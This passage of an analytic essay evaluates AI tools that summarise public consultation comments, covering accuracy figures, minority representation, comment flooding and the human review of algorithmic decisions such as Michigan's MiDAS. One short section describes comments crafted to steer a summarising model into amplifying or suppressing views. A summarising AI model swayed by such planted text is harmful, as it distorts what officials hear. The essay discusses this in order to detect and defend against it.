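The Department for Transport tested CAT in a blind evaluation and in live consultations. The blind evaluation used 9,100 answers to 11 questions, which people had already analysed without seeing CAT's results. In the live consultations, officials edited CAT's themes and researchers corrected its assignments of answers to themes. The department then compared the edited versions with the originals.

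| Task | Blind | Reviewers saw CAT's result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding themes: recall | 75% | 90% |
| Finding themes: precision | 50% | 91% |
| Assigning comments to themes: F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

In the blind evaluation, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified. Recall ranged from 57 to 85 percent depending on the question. Only half of CAT's themes matched a human one. The rest might have been real points that people missed, points they thought too minor to list, or points that CAT made up. The department cannot tell which, because it used another language model to match the two lists.

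The figures in the right-hand column can overstate a tool's performance because reviewers produce the "correct" answer by editing the tool's answer. If the comments contain ten themes and the tool finds seven, a reviewer might notice one omission and add it. The corrected list then has eight themes, so the tool's recall appears to be 7 out of 8, or 88 percent. Its actual recall is 70 percent, but the calculation leaves out the two themes that the reviewer also missed.

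Reviewers' deference to the software may explain only part of the gap between the columns. The live consultations also asked different questions, some used newer models, and officials who know the policy may have been right to accept themes that other analysts had overlooked. CAT's true performance in live use probably lies between the two columns.

The blind evaluation also allows a fair comparison with human coders. On all eight questions that trained crowd workers had coded, CAT agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with one another. For another question, two of the department's researchers had coded the same 50 answers. Their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. CAT's agreement with the human coding was 0.60. On this evidence, CAT sorts comments about as well as a trained crowd worker and perhaps less well than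 a professional researcher, although 50 answers are too few to settle the comparison with researchers.

Errors in the two tasks also compound. For the blind test of assignments, the department gave CAT themes that people had written. If CAT had instead used its own list, missed a quarter of the themes and caught 90 percent of the mentions of the others, it would have counted only about 68 percent of all mentions, assuming the missing themes were mentioned as often as the rest. Officials can prevent much of that loss by correcting the list before the software assigns anything.

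Publicity for CAT leaves most of this out. Google, which supplies the models, advertises "up to 90% accuracy (various measures used)", and *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) repeats the 90 percent. A reader needs to know which task the figure describes and whether the people checking the tool had already seen its result. A tool can also have a high percentage of "agreement" without identifying any themes. If a reviewer finds two of 20 possible themes in a comment, a tool that ticks none still agrees with the reviewer on the other 18, which is 90 percent.

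### Do the tools work equally well for everyone?

The Incubator for AI compared Consult's results for people who reported a disability or health condition with its results for people who did not. The F1 score was 0.819 for the first group and 0.815 for the second. Reviewers marked "none of the above" for 4.41 percent of the first group's answers and 4.39 percent of the second's. The rate was 5.80 percent for people who preferred not to say, a difference the team considered too small to matter in practice.

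This is reassuring about disabled respondents as a whole, but the category is broad. It includes both a fluent writer with back pain and someone with a learning disability who finds writing difficult. The reviewers had also seen Consult's result, so the check would miss any misreading they accepted.

The Department for Transport ran a blind check on more characteristics: age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. It found no systematic disadvantage, and no statistically significant difference exceeded three percentage points. Its respondents were about 1,200 people recruited through a website for paid research. Only 7 had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or over, so the check is weak evidence about the people most likely to struggle with an online form. It also covered only how the tool assigned comments to a list of issues. A tool can assign everybody's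 comments equally well even if the list omits what one group cares about, and AI summaries can under-represent minority views in this way.

### How many comments should officials read?

CAT's guidance includes a calculator for how large a sample of comments officials should read before approving the themes. In its example, a consultation has 5,000 comments and 15 themes, each raised in at least 5 percent of comments. The recommended sample is 120 comments, which gives officials about 95 percent confidence of seeing every theme at least once.

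A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If each theme appears in 5 percent of comments, the chance that a random sample of 120 misses a particular theme is 0.95 to the power 120, or about 0.2 percent. If the themes occur independently, the chance that the sample includes all 15 is 0.998 to the power 15, or about 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 5 percent. If only 1 percent of comments express a view, a sample of 120 has about a 30 percent chance of missing it (0.99^120). In a consultation of 5,000, that view belongs to 50 people. Officials would need to read about 300 comments for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Reviewers in the pilots took an average of 160 minutes per 100 comments, so this would take about eight hours instead of a little over three. The extra five hours seem worthwhile for a consultation on, say, wheelchair access to trains, where the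 people with the most at stake may be few.

An official who sees a comment once may also fail to recognise it as an issue. The department treats the calculator's figure as a starting point and tells reviewers to carry on if they keep finding themes that CAT missed. The software provides another safeguard because it has processed every comment, but both the software and the sample are probably most likely to miss rare views.

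#### CAT's search for rare points

For this reason CAT also searches for what the department calls "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that matter to the policy. A language model picks them out while generating the main themes. Officials then keep, reword or drop them, and the software identifies the comments that make each point. Officials might in this way see a signalling engineer's explanation of why a timetable cannot work, even if nobody else raised the problem.

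I would want this addition in any such tool. But deciding whether a point matters to the policy is a value judgement, and the model makes it first, so officials see only the points it selected. In one live consultation they received an average of 64 such points per question, and some users wanted clearer guidance on how these differed from main themes.

Nobody knows how many rare points CAT misses. The department reports recall of 90 percent, but it measured this only against lists that officials made by editing CAT's own. Reading a sample of 120 comments can't check this either, because the sample has an 89 percent chance of missing a point that five people out of 5,000 make. A department could test CAT by adding 20 invented comments, each with an unusual but relevant point, to a copy of the data. If CAT finds only 12 of the 20 points, officials know they need to read more of the comments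 themselves.

### Reporting the counts

People choose whether to answer a consultation, so 30 percent of comments can't be read as 30 percent of the public. In its internal guidance, the Department for Transport prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. The range CAT gives around each percentage shows only how much the figure would vary with a different sample of similar comments, and doesn't include the tool's own errors. In the blind evaluation, CAT's recall was 0.90 and its precision 0.71, which suggests that it assigned roughly a quarter more themes than people did.

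Comment counts will become less informative as comments get easier to produce. The researcher Chris Schmitz told Stokel-Walker that AI could quickly delegitimise public consent by flooding consultations, and noted that a tool for objecting to British planning applications already exists. A good argument deserves the same attention whether one person sends it or a program sends it 5,000 times. People have less to gain from flooding a consultation if officials report the reasons commenters give before the number of comments.

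### The savings, and what to do with them

According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult*, central government receives about 23 million answers to consultation questions a year, and analysing them by hand takes roughly 75,000 working days and costs £20 million. These figures imply about a minute and a half per answer. The government would save the full £20 million only if nobody checked the software's work. Checking every answer at Consult's median pace of 19 seconds would use up more than a fifth of the saving.

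Estimates of how much time Consult has saved so far differ. The Incubator for AI's *Building a Better Britain with AI* puts it at 200,000 hours, while the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* gives tens of thousands of hours across 38 live consultations in 10 departments.

The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, and could save £1.5 million to £4 million a year across the department. It calculates savings to date by comparison with people rigorously analysing every response. Departments sometimes analyse only a sample of a very large consultation, so the savings include some hours that nobody would have worked. In those cases, the benefit is that every comment gets some attention. According to Highways Magazine, the department says it can use the saved staff time for other things, but many people in its earlier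 research expected job losses.

The UK government plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. It opened a waiting list in July 2026 because demand exceeded capacity, according to the government's *Consult* (2026). Transport for London tells respondents in its *AI Public Disclosure Statement* that it may use their anonymised comments in controlled trials of AI analysis from March 2026.

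The evidence is older than these plans. The Incubator for AI's list of publications, which runs to June 2026, includes no evaluation of Consult after September 2025, and the Department for Transport published its evaluation of CAT in December 2025. Language models have improved a great deal since those tests, so the tools may well be better now. But the department found that small changes in its instructions to the model altered the results, and it had to rewrite and retest those instructions whenever it changed models. A department that adopts Consult in 2027 will therefore need to test it again.

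The Department for Transport recommends that staff concentrate on reviewing the themes and interpreting the results, which includes reading comments to find representative quotations. That seems right, but with the time saved, officials can also read all the comments that fit no theme, and the long submissions from organisations, as the water commission's staff did. They will often have to read widely anyway. For example, after the software had sorted 800 responses to a call for evidence on digital inclusion, staff still had to read them all to write the report.

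Some of the time should go into testing the tool on each new consultation. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, advise policymakers to keep the ability to do the work without the model, and a small blind test would give staff that practice. Before opening the software's results, two analysts could each assign the approved themes to the same 200 comments. At a minute and a half per comment, this would take each analyst about five hours. The department could then compare the results to see how well the tool did on that consultation and how much the two analysts disagreed.

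## Checking whose views the AI summary leaves out

A minister is more likely to read two pages of prose than a table of themes, and a language model can also write that prose. In the Canadian consultation, the ministry drafted the official summary from its models' output and copied parts of that output directly, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. Someone then has to check whether the summary includes the views of the people the decision will affect.

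An average score doesn't show whose views an AI summary leaves out. Suppose a city asks whether its buses should stop taking cash, and 1,000 people answer. For 960 of them, the issue is queues and convenience. The other 40 have no bank card and could no longer take the bus. The city scores two draft summaries from 0 to 1 on how well they reflect each answer. The first scores 0.9 for the 960 and 0.1 for the 40, which averages 0.868. The second scores 0.86 for everyone. If the city goes by the average, it will choose the first summary, which leaves out the views of the only people who could no longer travel.

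The city could compare scores group by group instead, but it would have to know who belongs to which group.

### A test with 3,000 opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI summaries with a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers recruited 300 Americans for each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs and tipping, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Five language models wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it.

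A high mark from an AI judge is weak evidence that contributors would recognise their views in a summary. Agencies will still be tempted to have a second language model grade the first one's summary, because human ratings are expensive. When the researchers tried this, the models' ratings never had a correlation above 0.4 with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. A small model that they trained on 3,600 of the human judgements reached about 0.48 on the rest. Differences between the human raters may account for part of the shortfall. Only one person rated each pairing of an opinion with a summary, so nobody knows how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed.

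The researchers used their trained judge to score summaries by 18 models. Average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62, so an agency would have gained little by switching to a better model. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and compared minority opinions with the rest. They defined a minority in two ways:

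- Self-reported: the writer believes that most people in the country think differently.
- Statistical: software finds the opinion unusual in meaning among those that take the same side or discuss the same topic.

Under both definitions, the summaries generally represented minority opinions less well. For self-reported minorities, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For statistical minorities, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers picked equally small groups at random, so group size doesn't explain it.

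Small average gaps like these can hide large individual ones. A gap of 0.08 could mean that every minority opinion scored slightly lower, or that one in ten scored 0.8 points lower and was almost left out of the summary. The scores also came from the trained judge rather than from people. If the judge gives unusual opinions lower scores however well a summary covers them, its scoring accounts for part of the gap.

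The two definitions of a minority opinion are a bigger limitation. Fewer than 10 percent of the minority opinions met both. One person who felt in the minority had written only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data would help, while the software picked out someone who uses AI to brew kombucha. Both definitions would miss a factory worker who expects to lose her job because of a tariff, if she writes what many others write and assumes that most people agree with her. An agency that wants to know whether its summary covers the people most affected has to ask respondents how the decision would affect them.

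### An audit of the Canadian summaries

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examined two of Canada's official summaries, one on education and skills and the other on safety and public trust. Mahajan's software converted each submission, and each of the six sentences in the matching summary, into numbers that represent its meaning. A submission's coverage score was its similarity to the summary sentence closest to it in meaning.

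In a revised version of the paper, Mahajan compared both summaries with random text of exactly the same length. The summaries covered the public's views better on average, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on which software measured meaning. The first version, in April 2026, had reported that both summaries covered those views worse than six randomly chosen submissions would have.

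The April version also counted participants as effectively excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average. This came to 17 percent of participants on one topic and 15 percent on the other. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16 percent of people fall below that line however good the summary is, so we can learn very little from these percentages.

Of the 193 submissions in a group that distrusted technology and its oversight, 88 percent fell below the line, as did 79 percent of the 173 that criticised educational technology. None of the 335 submissions about workforce skills did. The revised version still reports low coverage of the same two critical groups.

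However, dissenting views were not always left out. Fewer than 1 percent of submissions sceptical of AI in education fell below the threshold, compared with half of those making the moderate demand for transparency and regulation. Short answers also tended to score differently from long ones. Similarity is an imperfect measure of representation, because this kind of software can rate "people trust AI" as close to "people do not trust AI".

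Mahajan also selected passages from the submissions, up to the same total length as the official summary. These passages covered the submissions better than the summary did, both on average and for the worst-served submissions. The ministry therefore cannot blame the omissions entirely on lack of space, though a string of extracts would be harder to read.

### Asking a model to speak for a group

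An official who notices that a group is missing might ask a language model what that group would have said. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works. They collected 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations from 2016 to 2026. For 558 proposed rules, they asked language models how each rule should change and compared the answers with what real commenters had written.

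Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched one that a person had made. This may not be a failure, since a new human commenter would also raise some new points. But the models also argued differently from people. About 60 percent of the points from GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, concerned procedure, compared with 16 percent of people's. It argued from experience in 0.8 percent of its points, compared with 5.8 percent for people, and expressed outright opposition in 5 percent, compared with 30 percent for people.

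The researchers then told the models to write as a particular group, such as a labour union. The models changed their stance, and most wrote far more, but they kept making procedural and economic arguments. Three quarters of the unions' arguments were about safety, compared with 6 percent of the models' arguments. Agreement with what unions had said changed by only a few points for OpenAI's models, and by 10 to 18 points for Meta's Llama models.

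Supplying evidence from other real comments helped GPT-5 more than any assigned role did, raising its match rate from 18 to 25 percent. The models apparently lacked information more than instructions, so the experiment is stronger evidence against simulated citizens than against AI summaries. A summarising tool is given the comments, whereas these models had to predict what people would say. Spangher and colleagues still worry that such a tool would reduce every debate to what a typical lawyer would say. It could turn a nurse's account of a night shift into a line about staffing procedures, which is a reason to keep some of the original words.

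A ministry consults partly to learn what it doesn't know. A crane operator may know that the harness required by a new rule catches on the ladder. A model told to write as a crane operator would more likely produce objections about cost or paperwork. The ministry would then receive the union's opposition to the rule, but with arguments the ministry could have thought of itself.

Simulation works better for choosing between existing options. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes an experiment with 67 policies from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Models trained on volunteers' choices between pairs of policies predicted other choices more accurately than the assumption that people always prefer their own side's proposals. Better models will presumably improve on this, and may also improve on the results in DOCKET.

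But even a correct prediction would not give the crane operator the chance to be heard that Dahl requires. Simulated commenters are more useful before a consultation opens, when officials can use them, for example, to find a confusing question while they can still rewrite it.

### Steered summaries and inflated numbers

Some comments are written to manipulate the AI summary. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* studies text designed to make a summarising model amplify one view, suppress another or shift the apparent consensus. Software can screen for such text, but officials should also read the original comments behind any surprising conclusion and rerun the summary without the suspect ones.

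Inflating the number of comments takes less skill. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the US government's main site for comments on proposed rules, could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test that raised one total from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has since removed the question from the form.

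Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US agencies are not legally required to consider how many comments they receive and have to concentrate on the substance. A board of politicians may still find a large number of comments hard to ignore.

#### Twenty thousand emails in California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, rejected proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters by seven votes to five. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that the board, which usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Agency insiders thought the emails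 had almost certainly influenced the vote, although dozens of local governments and about 100 business and community groups had also opposed the proposal.

The agency's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive suggested people might have forgotten. He said AI had not written the letters, but would not explain how the company had produced them or found the senders. The agency said it had too few replies to reach a conclusion.

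It was right about that, because even if the five people who replied were a random sample, three denials would be compatible with anything from about 15 to 95 percent of the emails being false. A hundred random replies would have narrowed the uncertainty to about 10 percentage points either way. Since so few people answered, the agency would have had to contact a great many senders to get that many replies, preferably within days of receiving the emails.

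A campaign of real people can look the same as a fake one. CiviClick says it approached more than half a million people in the region. A resident who clicked "send" under a ready-made letter took part, even if she later forgot. But a forger could put her neighbour's name on the same letter without asking. Agencies can group near-identical letters and read one from each group, as Spangher and colleagues did, but AI can now word every letter differently. Stricter identity checks would stop some forgers, but also some real people who have no documents or fear retaliation.

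California responded with SB 1159, a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). It forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a public agency, and lets agencies use tools to check for AI. People may still use a chatbot to help with their own letters, provided they don't write more often than an ordinary person would, as the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) explains. If AI really played no part in the email campaign that prompted the law, the law would not have applied to it, and any forged names would fall under other laws.

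An agency that cannot settle who sent the letters can still report each argument once and state separately how many senders it has confirmed.

### Five checks and their costs

Mahajan argues that without special auditing tools a government can have only two of scale, efficiency and accountability. Most checks on a summary use up some of the time the software saved. The estimates below are for a hypothetical consultation with 10,000 comments and a summary of 40 statements, and assume a person needs 90 seconds per comment.

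Officials can link every statement to the comments that support it. Checking five comments per statement means reading 200, which takes about five hours and should expose most invented or exaggerated claims. This check won't reveal omissions, because a comment left out of the summary has no link, so the software should also list the comments that support no statement. If the ministry gave each respondent a reference number, the illustrator could look up her answer and see whether it supported any statement. If the ministry publishes the links, it needs to anonymise the comments carefully, because neighbours in a small town may recognise a story even without a name.

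People can also read a random sample of comments before they see the summary, write down the main points and then check whether the summary includes them. Since a random sample usually includes few comments from a small group, they should read extra comments from the people most affected. If 100 of the respondents depend on home care that the policy would cut, reading 50 of their comments at 90 seconds each takes 75 minutes. But the form must ask whether people receive home care, which is private information, and anyone running a fake campaign can falsely answer yes.

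A separate section for rare views prevents popular ones from crowding them out. It needs a rule for what gets in, or it will fill up with trivial comments. Officials could include any comment that describes a serious harm or identifies a factual mistake, however few people raise it, and state how many did so that readers don't overestimate its support. Checking those claims takes expertise as well as time. A lobbyist can also get into the section with a single original letter, so the section should name the sender when it is an organisation.

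#### Rival models

Hildebrandt calls her proposal "agonistic machine learning", after the idea that open conflict between rival views is healthy in politics. She would require governments and companies that base decisions on machine learning to explore other ways of representing the same person, event or action as data and modelling it. For a consultation, that could mean using a second model or dividing the comments differently.

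Geist used two other AI tools to check the Canadian government's account of its experts' papers. This kind of check takes little computing, but resolving the differences between summaries takes work. If two summaries list 12 points each and share nine, somebody has to trace the other six back to the comments. An AI judge cannot be trusted to do this, because such judges matched human judgments poorly in the DeliberationBank study.

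Two models may also leave out the same views. Without an assigned role, four of the five models in DOCKET produced outputs that agreed less with labour unions than with any other group. Comparing summaries of different groups' comments may therefore reveal more than comparing summaries from different suppliers' models. A housing department could have tenants' and landlords' comments summarised separately, then check whether the joint summary includes the main points of both. Someone has to choose the groups, but readers can see and dispute that choice.

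#### Returning the draft to contributors

The people who wrote the comments are the best judges of whether a summary reflects what they said. An agency can send them the draft and ask which of their points it leaves out. The question should be that narrow because otherwise many will argue for their side again. If 200 people reply and each reply takes five minutes to check, the checking takes about 17 hours, plus two or three weeks of waiting for replies.

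Those who reply will not be typical, because organisations with paid staff are more likely to answer than a carer with two jobs. Officials should therefore treat a correction as a reason to reread the comments, not as an extra vote. They can also call a few people from the groups most affected, and publish the changes they made and the requests they refused.

### Noveck's five standards

Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants to consult the public, published standards for AI-assisted listening in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026). She asks that it be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, let readers trace conclusions back to the evidence, let the people represented contest the result, and connect clearly to decisions that matter.

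These standards are good but hard to meet together. In a 500-word summary about cash on buses, a strictly proportionate account gives the 40 people without bank cards 20 words, which is too few to explain how they would get to work. Giving them 100 words preserves the disagreement but may suggest that a fifth of the respondents share their problem. Putting the number of people next to their argument solves most of this.

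Traceability can also make people less frank. A tenant may not describe her landlord's threats if he could follow a link to her comment. An agency can keep these links private and let an independent auditor follow them, but the public then has to trust the auditor.

People need time to contest the summary before the cabinet uses it to make a decision. A three-week correction period is too long if the cabinet decides in two. The agency also needs time to investigate suspicious comments, because a firm promise to act on the results gives campaigns more reason to flood the consultation. If the agency cannot move the decision date, it should give the cabinet the draft summary with the unresolved complaints attached.

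## Making officials' review of algorithmic results work

Software that sorts comments affects what a government hears, but when software scores or selects individuals, someone can lose her income or home. Governments usually respond to that danger by having an official check each result before it takes effect.

Of the 41 policies that Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He objects to all of them because people are mostly bad at checking algorithmic results, and because the promise of a check makes a poor tool look safe enough to use.

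A quick approval is enough to get round a ban on solely automated decisions, as with Germany's section 35a, but Green doubts that officials with real discretion do much better. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges tend to err the other way. They often override risk-score recommendations to release defendants, and several studies found that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining to officials how the software produced its result may not help, because in some experiments explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

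Reviewing algorithmic results is difficult partly because agencies buy a tool that they expect to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

Green's second objection is about blame. Austria's public employment service praises its algorithm as objective and precise, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when critics point out its limits. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He doesn't want to remove officials from these decisions, but his approval procedure would make an agency prove that officials improve the results.

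### How people check a machine's answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result and discount evidence against it. An official may follow bad advice despite contrary evidence in the file, or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 Americans recruited online. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had read the right greenhouse gas figure from each. The researchers had written the "AI" answers themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong answers.

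Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected an answer. This small extra effort led them to reject fewer answers, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias. But they also rejected fewer correct answers, and their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for the others.

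The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82 percent of misspelled figures and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as an emission. Similarly, a government official might notice a mistyped date of birth but miss that the software has misapplied the law.

People who distrusted AI were more accurate because they let fewer errors through. A bonus for the best performers made no difference, but it was small, at 75 pence for the top tenth.

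Rejecting correct advice can be a bigger problem than automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 9.0 percent of the time, and the cadets did so 3.9 percent of the time. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

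Experiments on paid volunteers may also exaggerate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it, or none, when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Volunteers have little reason to try hard. Officials have more reason, but they also have many files to get through, and the case of the London police officers suggests that professionals can show this bias too.

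### When review adds as many errors as it removes

Suppose an algorithm decides 10,000 cases and gets 5 percent of them, or 500, wrong. Officials review every case and fix 40 percent of the errors, or 200, but they also overturn 2 percent of the 9,500 correct results, or 190. That leaves 500 − 200 + 190 = 490 errors, only ten fewer than without the reviews.

For yes-or-no decisions, the break-even rule is simple. Let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *c* the share of wrong results that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of correct results that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

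*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

With an error rate of 5 percent, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a correct one. The better the algorithm, the harder this gets:

| Algorithm's error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases | Break-even rate of wrongful overturning, if reviewers catch 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 500 | 2.1% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 10% |

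This also explains why review helped in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Anyone who accepted all the AI's answers would have been right on only three of seven tables, or 43 percent, while participants were right on about two thirds. Reviewers with that accuracy would make the results of a tool that was right 95 percent of the time much worse.

The rule weights all errors equally, though some usually do more harm than others. If the 200 corrections saved honest families from losing their benefits and the 190 mistakes let some cheats keep a small overpayment, the review was well worth doing.

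Agencies can also do better by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose the software can pick out 1,000 doubtful cases that contain 300 of the 500 errors. Reviewers with the same abilities would correct 120 of those errors and wrongly overturn 14 of the 700 correct results. That would leave 394 errors instead of 490, with a tenth of the work. But 200 of those errors would be among the 9,000 cases nobody reads, so officials should still check a random sample of those cases.

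### The child protection trial

Officials worked with an algorithm much more successfully in a trial in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied a large county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss reports of possible child abuse or neglect. The teams send an investigator to about 30 percent of the families.

The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services. For 17 months from November 2020, the system randomly chose whether the team would see each household's scores. The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills looked up the children's later hospital visits across the whole state, so their results did not depend on the agency's view of which children had come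 to harm.

Children whose scores the teams could see had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also lower for these children, and that difference narrowly met the threshold. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them.

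The findings on inequality are promising but much less certain. When the scores were hidden, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children came to more harm than other children. These gaps were at least 50 percent smaller when teams could see the scores, but the reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result because of a mistake in the statistical software commands.

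The teams also seemed to investigate Black families more fairly when they could see the scores. Among children with below-median scores, teams that could not see the scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a non-Black child. Teams that could see them investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

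The social workers investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they were not simply following the scores. But they chose better which children to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, and investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent. In their notes, the teams mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history, so the team could give more attention to what was new. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases.

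They also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this would have done no better than social workers who had the scores. It would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

#### Why it went better

The trial doesn't refute Green, because he criticises having people approve or overturn a tool's decisions, and this tool made no decisions for the social workers to review. Green himself suggests that tools which support a decision may work better than tools which recommend one.

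The conditions were also unusually good. The workers heard the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use, before they looked at the score. They knew what the score was based on and could ignore it without consequences for their careers. The whole team had to agree on what to do.

Their training used examples of cases that the score should not decide. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would have a low score, even though the law would require an investigation. They also had time to talk. About a quarter of their discussions took 15 minutes or longer, whereas participants in the emissions experiment spent less than a minute on each table.

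Grimon and Mills varied only whether teams could see the scores, so they cannot tell which of these conditions mattered. An agency that uses the same software but has each worker review a file alone in four minutes can't assume it will get the same results.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan, by contrast, took officials out of most of the process. The 2008 recession had left its unemployment agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state's auditor found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The agency also laid off many of its staff, according to the Wisconsin Law Review.

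Court records describe how MiDAS handled a case:

1. It compared what a claimant had reported with what employers had reported. Where an employer gave only a quarterly total, MiDAS spread the money evenly over the weeks of the quarter, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained.
2. If the two records differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with ten days to reply.
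3. It found the claimant guilty of fraud if she chose certain answers or did not reply.
4. It sent a notice demanding repayment and a penalty, which became final unless she protested within 30 days.
5. It collected the money by taking her tax refund or part of her wages.

Step 1 repeats the income averaging of Australia's Robodebt scheme. If a woman lost her job halfway through a quarter and truthfully reported no wages after that, averaging would make it look as if she had hidden some.

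Step 3 turned that discrepancy into an accusation of dishonesty. According to the 2019 appeal ruling on vLex, the claimants alleged in their lawsuit that the questionnaire gave no reason for the agency's suspicion, and that MiDAS sent it to online accounts many people had stopped using. Someone who had found work and no longer logged in could therefore be labelled a fraudster for not replying.

In August 2015, the agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases. Michigan Building Trades (2017) reported that the agency then reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. These figures are the source of the 93 percent error rate usually quoted for MiDAS.

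The full review gave a somewhat lower figure. It covered 62,784 cases that people had not appealed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator, for a total of about 44,000 false findings of fraud. The agency added that most of these people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat.

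The investigators may not have halved the error rate themselves, because the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to them. An error rate of 44 percent is also still terrible. Staff often had little room for judgment, and an official who follows the same rule as the software will make the same mistake. Even in cases that were not fully automated, the agency's rules required a finding of fraud if the claimant had not answered the questionnaire, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). Partway through its review of the cases that had involved staff, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency traced 72 percent of the reversals to averaged wages, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

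The problem may have continued after staff took over all fraud decisions from the computer. A lawyer for the claimants told Metro Times that staff were still applying many of the same abusive standards.

#### Courts and compensation

Some people lost their homes and others went bankrupt because of MiDAS, as Carr describes. The agency told one man, Grant Bauserman, that he owed $19,910 and took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, cancelled the debt and returned the money.

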